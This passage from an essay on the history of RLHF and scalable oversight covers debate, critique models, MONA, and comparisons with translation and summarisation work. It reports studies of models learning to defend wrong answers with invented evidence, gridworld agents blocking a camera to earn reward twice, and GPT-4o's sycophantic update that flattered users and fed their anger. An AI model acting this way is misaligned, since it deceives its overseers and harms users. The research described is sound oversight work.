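Researchers were still working on debate in 2025 and 2026. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, use debate as the basis for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, examines whether honesty is enough.

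*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debates in which one plan fixes a speaker's evidence, claims and conclusion, and a separate plan changes only the style. If a debater wins more often in one style than in another, the difference therefore can't come from the facts. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method, which bears directly on the 2018 worry about human judges.

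Law courts have long had adversaries argue before a judge who knows less than they do, a comparison Irving and colleagues make themselves. But this use of argument seems new in RL from human comparisons. Earlier methods tried to reduce the rater's effort, and none included a second agent whose job was to expose the first one's flaws.

### Pointing out the flaws

A written critique is a simpler kind of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to answer prompts about a passage, such as "Summarize the story's setting", and to point out flaws in the answers. People then looked for flaws in summaries of long passages, some with eight model-written critiques and some without.

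To be sure that the flaws existed, the researchers asked some labelers to write summaries that each hid a mistake. Other labelers found the hidden mistake 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them. People found something to criticize in 54% of the model's own summaries without critiques and in 78% with them. The average grade was 5.6 out of 7 without critiques and 4.9 with them. A reward model trained on the unaided grades would probably have overrated the summaries.

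Labelers wrote down flaws and gave grades instead of choosing between two summaries. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. They measured only how much the assistance helped labelers judge, and did not train a new summarizer on the assisted judgments.

Critiques fail when the model doesn't mention a flaw. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling that an answer was poor than at explaining why, and they found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. They take this to mean that a model may have relevant knowledge that it can't, or doesn't, put into a critique.

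McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, went further and trained the critic itself with RLHF. Because the people rating the critiques might miss the same bugs as everyone else, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The contractor who inserted a bug then ranked that description alongside three critiques from models, and could easily see which critiques had found the bug. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic, CriticGPT.

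Software engineers have long planted known bugs to test reviewers, but here the planted bugs supplied comparisons for training. The resulting critic caught many more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the critic.

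Results on naturally occurring mistakes are less clear because the sources report different comparisons. Raters preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases, over human critiques according to the paper's abstract, but over ChatGPT's according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

The critic also reports bugs that don't exist, and OpenAI found that these false reports sometimes caused its trainers to make labeling mistakes. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. The tests used short answers, and mostly covered errors that someone could point to in one place. McAleese and colleagues still considered them more realistic than earlier tests of debate, which mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read.

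### Wrong answers that convince

Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and had people check the answers without any help. In one task, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

The reading task was tried with two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

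The checkers were 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students experienced in Python. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The table shows how often the checkers accepted an answer as correct when both the original and the trained model had been wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers, in percentage points |
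|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, reward from chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The training barely changed the models' correctness, but they gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the checker wrote, including tests the model had never seen. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often.

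The finding needs a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment. They found that the reward model never saw the passages, and that the training program cut the policy's copies so short that about 86–88% of them didn't contain the answer. Under these conditions, a policy can't learn to answer correctly and is rewarded for answers that sound correct.

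When both models received the full text and a newer language model was allowed to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. With the newer model but the shortened text, the hacking also disappeared, although accuracy stayed near chance. These tests covered only the version with chat preferences, and the study was not repeated with human checkers. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, which may have affected those results.

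*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of this critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that the missing passages are realistic because people with little time can't check a long article either, and that many companies cut texts short to save computation.

The reply is reasonable about the raters but less convincing about the policy, because someone training a model to answer questions about a story would normally let it read the story. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to persuade people when telling the truth earns it no reward, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. It may be more relevant to tasks where nobody can supply the missing information.

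### An agent that plans only one step ahead

Instead of improving the rater, a designer can give the agent less reason to fool one. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) lets an agent plan only h steps ahead, while an overseer who looks further rates each action. The agent maximizes

A₀ + γA₁ + … + γ^(h−1) A_(h−1)

where A₀ is the overseer's approval of the current action, A₁ of the next, and so on. With h = 1 this is close to Arthur, the agent in Christiano's essay on approval, and to TAMER.

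*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA on a small grid where a camera watches the agent. The agent can score twice by pushing a box in front of the camera. In published results, agents trained with ordinary RL did this 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to recognize good and bad behavior from examples. With the best version, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

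Heath attributes this to too little training. The best run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned to do anything has had little opportunity to cheat, so the trial can't show whether a learned overseer would stay safe with more training.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

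OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

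Before release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. The automated evaluations were mostly positive, but none tested for flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Unlike the raters who watched the gripper, the users in this case could see everything they were judging. But they couldn't see how the advice would affect their lives, and a button under a reply doesn't measure that. The company had also relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so the test was likely to miss the problem. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same overlap.

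Of these cases, this is the clearest evidence that it can happen in a deployed product. But OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of several changes made together, and the company published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

### What reached ChatGPT

Debate and recursive reward modeling have mostly remained research ideas, with little effect on how companies train their models. In 2018 both were proposals, with one experiment on digits between them, and OpenAI's 2025 description of how it trains ChatGPT mentions neither. According to that description, the company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses, then uses RL with signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules of behavior, and whether users like them.

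Critiques came closer to being used. In June 2024 OpenAI said it was "beginning the work to integrate" models like CriticGPT into its labeling for RLHF. It isn't clear from the 2025 description whether raters now have them. Language models that do the rating themselves, as in Anthropic's work on harmlessness, have become common. But they replace the person's judgment instead of improving it, and a model can have blind spots of its own.

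After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised mainly to change the steps between training and release. It said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try a model early, give more weight to testers' impressions, and hold back a release over behavior problems even when the metrics look good.

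## Similar work done for other reasons, and how participants judge the change

Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups trained systems on human judgments without presenting the work as safety research. Any design feature these systems share with the 2017 method probably didn't need a safety motive, though the comparison is rough. Four of the five studies compared here deal with text and one with a video game.

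### What the other groups wanted

Translation researchers wanted cheaper training data. A translation system normally learns from sentences that people have translated, but a bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than write one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017), the system translated a sentence, received a rating and improved by RL, without seeing a correct translation.

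A program rated each translation by how closely its wording matched a human translation (a measure called BLEU), then distorted the score as a person might, by rounding it, shifting it or adding noise. The researchers fitted the noise to real ratings of 7,200 sentences. For example, if a translation's average rating was 40 out of 100, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 26. With realistic noise, the system learned about as well as it did from exact scores.

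In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used feedback from real people. An earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of an online shop had given to translated product titles had failed, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable. They asked 14 university students to compare 400 pairs of translated sentences from TED talks, and 16 to rate the same 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. They then trained reward models on the answers and used them to improve a translation system.

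Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) aimed for speed in *Deep TAMER*. They extended TAMER, which learns from live signals of approval, to work from the images of an Atari bowling game. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes.

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) wanted a program that could learn to summarize a set of news articles without human-written summaries. A user compares pairs of candidate summaries, the program ranks all the candidates, and RL then builds a summary that should rank near the top. They called the method APRIL, also the name of Akrour and colleagues' 2012 algorithm.

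In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) objected to ROUGE, the word-overlap metric usually used as the reward for training summarizers. They wrote that it "severely misleads the RL agents". People judged only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good to be good. They replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings.

| Study | Stated reason | Judges and amount of feedback | Reward model | Choice of material | Check on the reward |
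|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Tasks without a written reward; safety | Mostly contractors; 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Three deep networks | Pairs on which the networks disagreed | New comparisons during training, and a test without them |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2017) | Cheaper feedback | A program; ratings for about 165,000 sentences per language pair | None | The system's own translations | No learned reward to check |
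| Warnell and colleagues (2017) | Faster training | 9 people; about 1,000 signals each | One deep network | Whatever the agent was doing | The game's score |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) | Cheaper feedback | 14 students for pairs, 16 for ratings; 800 translations | One deep network | Pairs of similar length but different quality | Sampling close to the system's likeliest translations; BLEU |
| Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) | No need for human-written summaries | A program; 10 or 100 comparisons per set of articles | Weighted sum | Summaries the model was least sure about | 7 people compared and rated some final summaries |
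| Böhm and colleagues (2019) | A better reward than ROUGE | Crowdworkers; 2,500 summaries, five ratings each | Small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model | Existing dataset | People rated the final summaries |

### What they did without a safety motive

*Deep TAMER* shows that a deep reward model that takes a game's screen as input didn't require a safety motive. Two screens of the bowling game contain 51,200 numbers, too many to learn from in 15 minutes of human feedback. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained a network to compress them to 100 numbers, using screens from random play and no feedback. The trainers' feedback then only had to train a small network that took those 100 numbers as input.

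On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine trainers trained an agent that played better than they did. Standard deep RL had failed at Bowling even after at least 50 million steps. The game suits Warnell and colleagues' method, though, because each ball takes only a few decisions and the result appears within seconds. Warnell and colleagues said they used deep networks because of recent progress in deep learning. They pointed out that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps of practice, while theirs needs a few thousand steps and a laptop.

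Some work in this group also fitted a reward to a few judgments and reused it many times. Artem Sokolov and colleagues had trained text systems on comparisons by 2016, but their method used each answer for only one update. It needed hundreds of thousands of answers, even when they came from a program that never made mistakes. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych separated learning the preferences from learning to summarize, so that their ranking could supply any number of rewards. Their method did at least as well with 10 comparisons as the older one did with 100.

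Gao, Meyer and Gurevych set their summarizer's reward to a candidate summary's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the model gives a strange summary a score of 50 and all the ordinary ones scores between 1 and 2. The strange summary would dominate training if the raw scores were the rewards, but when 10,000 candidates are ranked by position, its reward is only 0.0001 higher than the next one's. Amodei and colleagues had suggested capping rewards as a defense against reward hacking. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych used positions to avoid assumptions about the user's underlying scores, and the cap was a side effect.

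After 100 error-free answers, the correlation between the learned ranking and the true one was 0.59 if the program asked about the summaries it was least sure of, and 0.38 if it asked at random. With the noisiest simulated user, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.33 and 0.31). One of the simulated users answered at random 10% of the time, the same rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed in their 2017 paper. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych based this user on a 2010 model by Viappiani and Boutilier, so research on recommendations had a version of that assumption seven years earlier.

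The groups disagreed about whether to ask people for comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues measured reliability with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between students was about the same for comparisons (0.24) and ratings (0.23). Agreement on ratings rose to 0.28 once the researchers corrected for students who rated generously or harshly, a correction that comparisons don't allow. When students judged the same material twice, they agreed with themselves more on comparisons (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few students this difference could be due to chance. The translation system's BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings, and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons.

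Böhm and colleagues got better results by training on pairs, using the same formula and loss as in 2017. But they made their pairs out of ratings, so their experiment compares two ways of training on the same judgments, whereas Kreutzer and colleagues compared two ways of asking people for judgments. Neither result conflicts with the 2017 finding that comparisons are a good training signal for robots.

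Kreutzer and colleagues also tried to keep their system from producing translations "far outside the training domain" of its reward model. During RL they sampled translations at a "temperature" of 0.5, which squares each word's probability and rescales the results. If one word has a probability of 95% and the only alternative 5%, the alternative's chance falls to about 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues gave a similar purpose, among others, for their KL penalty a year later. Lowering the temperature is a weaker safeguard than the penalty because it keeps translations close to those the system currently rates most probable, not close to the system's starting point, so small changes can still add up.

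Researchers outside AI safety also thought that RL might be aiming at the wrong target. Nguyen and colleagues criticized earlier translation work for assuming that the rating a system receives is exactly what its designers want to improve. Böhm and colleagues centered their whole argument on a misleading reward, which they treated as a problem of bad summaries rather than dangerous systems.

In 2018, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych used a mixture of ROUGE scores as their simulated user, on the grounds that such scores follow people's preferences closely. In 2019, all three helped show that ROUGE is a poor guide to which summary of an article people prefer, so a method that learns quickly from a ROUGE-based user may learn less quickly from a person. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), their follow-up to the 2018 experiment, also tested the approach with real users and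 reported that the users could easily give reliable preferences.

### What only the 2017 work and its successors did

None of the five studies collected comparisons in the background while the agent trained. Deep TAMER's trainers had to watch the agent live, Nguyen and colleagues' system needed a rating of each translation before it could learn from it, and the other three groups gathered their judgments before RL began. The safety motive probably doesn't explain this difference. A pretrained translation system already produces sentences worth judging, so a fixed set of judgments is somewhat useful. The Hopper leg began by flailing, and a reward model can't learn people's preferences about a backflip from comparisons of flailing.

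Attention to exploitation of the learned reward is a clearer difference. Kreutzer and colleagues took a precaution against it, and Böhm and colleagues had people rate the results, but none of the five groups set out to measure how far a policy can push a learned reward before true quality falls. Safety researchers ran experiments of this kind in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Kreutzer and colleagues could have run one, since they had both a reward model and an independent score for every translation. Plotting one against the other during longer training would have given a curve much like those from the later experiments.

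Five cases are too few for more than a rough judgment, and they aren't independent of the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. Kreutzer and colleagues took their formula for comparisons from that work, and the 2017 and 2018 papers on bowling and summaries both cite it. The comparison can show that people adopted these parts for other reasons, but not that they would have thought of all of them without the 2017 work.

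The summarization work, however, has an older source in preference-based RL. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and they thank Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth, who both worked on preference-based RL before 2017 and co-wrote the survey of the field. Preference-based RL was therefore applied to text through a separate line of research.

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a method that uses people's comparisons to learn how a simulated car should drive. They presented it as robotics, but one of them, Anca Dragan, had co-written a 2016 paper on value alignment with Stuart Russell, so it is hard to count the driving work as research without a safety influence.

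### What robotics took up afterward

Sadigh's work on a car kept the older design, in which the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features and the questions are carefully constructed. Other researchers in robotics and control adopted much of the 2017 design. According to Akrour's 2024 account, the usual deep method keeps the neural reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula and the stored clips, and often uses several reward models.

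The changes since then mostly aim to use fewer comparisons. PEBBLE, from 2021, has the agent explore before anyone answers a question and rewards it for reaching situations unlike those it has already stored, so the first comparisons show more varied behavior than an untrained robot would produce. Other researchers have returned to choosing questions by planning. Their program samples two reward functions that both fit the answers so far, finds a good policy for each, and shows the user one attempt by each policy. The program provably finds the policy the user likes best eventually, but it has to solve an RL problem before every question. A 2024 version halves this work by reusing the previous policy as one of the two.

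These researchers mostly didn't adopt human raters. Akrour says that most of the research uses simulated users, and that little is known about how well they match real ones. Simulated users make experiments easier to repeat, but relying on them also means that the 2017 work's use of contractors, one of its more distinctive parts, influenced robotics less than its reward network did.

Akrour gives practical reasons for avoiding written rewards. Rewards have to come often enough for the agent to learn, they have to balance conflicting goals, a small change in them can alter behavior a lot, and some tasks need a different reward for each person. He doesn't list safety, although the 2017 work is central to his talk. Reward hacking is a more visible concern in some recent control research, such as the 2025 method that uses comparisons to repair a written reward and the 2026 tests of reward models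 that evaluate robots from video.

### Two names for one method

Akrour treats preference-based RL and RLHF as two names for the same thing, and remarks that people mostly use "RLHF" for language models. Kaufmann and colleagues find the terms hard to separate. They note that Christiano and colleagues called their work preference-based RL, though later papers often cite it as a founding work of RLHF.

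In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF more broadly than preference-based RL, based on their reading of current usage. Preference-based RL covers relative judgments, such as comparisons and rankings, while RLHF also covers numerical scores, corrections, advice on actions, spoken or written comments, and unintentional signals. By this definition, the students' five-point ratings of translations could count as RLHF but not as preference-based RL, while the 2017 backflip training counts as both. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey, had also co-written the 2012 paper *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

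Some writers distinguish the two terms differently, associating RLHF with reward models and preference-based RL with training a policy directly. That doesn't match current practice with language models, where DPO trains the policy directly and is usually called RLHF. Akrour puts DPO in the same branch as Fürnkranz and colleagues' 2012 method.

Safety research had little to do with the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). Kaufmann and colleagues date the term RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022, but Nguyen and colleagues called machine translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback" in July 2017, and they were motivated by cost. Safety research did produce the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", which Christiano proposed in 2016 for agents that get feedback on only part of their experience. Amodei and colleagues discussed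 it in their list of safety problems, but Kaufmann and colleagues find that recent papers seem to use it less.

Lambert and colleagues trace the method's origins much further back. They follow the idea of measuring preferences from a 1662 book on logic, through Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, to twentieth-century economics. They follow the idea of maximizing reward through psychology and control engineering. On this view, safety researchers combined traditions that economists, psychologists and engineers had built separately.

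For language models, however, Lambert and colleagues give safety research a larger role, tracing RLHF to DeepMind's 2018 proposal for aligning agents through reward modeling. This account fits the line of work at OpenAI from Ziegler and colleagues to ChatGPT, but it fits the wider history less well. Kreutzer and colleagues were already using learned rewards to train a translation system in 2018, and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* came out in September 2019, the same month as Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

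### What Christiano says would have happened

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he did the work, in response to people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. He writes that since 2015 he had expected the simplest workable approach to alignment to be having people judge an AI system's actions by their likely consequences, then training the system on those judgments. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge.

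Before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in that trouble. They thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more boring reasons. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would turn to its deeper problems. If he remembers this correctly, it explains a good deal about the 2017 design. To show that the method was practical, the work could use an old formula and a crude way of choosing questions, but it had to show that training took little human time.

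Human raters were included partly to make the work more persuasive. Christiano says he considered using only feedback from a program, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. Most earlier researchers had used only simulated feedback, as many in robotics still do.

Christiano and his colleagues also wanted to move to language models early, because they considered language the most important domain for studying alignment. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a full version in the first half of 2018, but a team that Geoffrey Irving had started completed OpenAI's first project of this kind in 2019.

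Christiano says that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". In his view, his group did it before it mattered commercially, and others would have done it once it did. He thinks they might have used a cruder technique that gave developers less control over the reward, or that language models might by then have been good enough to predict people's preferences without new human data. Anthropic moved partly in that direction in 2022, when it used a model to judge harmlessness.

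A commenter on the post objected that the work made no difference if others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He added that most contributions to science and engineering are of this kind.

Another commenter doubted that others would have done RLHF soon, arguing that by the time ChatGPT came out, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team, which he thought had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good, since Schulman specialized in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3. The commenter found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and asked for an example from an organization without that connection.

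The translation and summarization studies are partly such an example. By 2018 and 2019, academics with no stated safety motive were learning rewards from human judgments of text, which supports Christiano's view that the method was coming anyway. But these projects were small, with 800 translations or 2,500 summaries, and used much weaker models. They are little evidence of when a company would have paid for the large labeling effort behind a product like ChatGPT, which was the commenter's question.

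Christiano's account is limited as evidence because he wrote it in January 2023, more than five years after the events and two months after ChatGPT's release, to defend work that people were criticizing him for. His essay on approval and the 2016 list of safety problems confirm that he had the motive before the experiments. But his descriptions of the conversation with Amodei and of what other researchers thought of the idea before 2017 rest on his memory.

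He also concedes that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He had wanted the basic method early so that work on harder problems, such as debate and splitting tasks into parts, could follow. He expected those ideas to start giving interesting results with language models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but says his estimate was off by about two orders of magnitude. He writes that most of the follow-up work didn't go well at the scale of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models.
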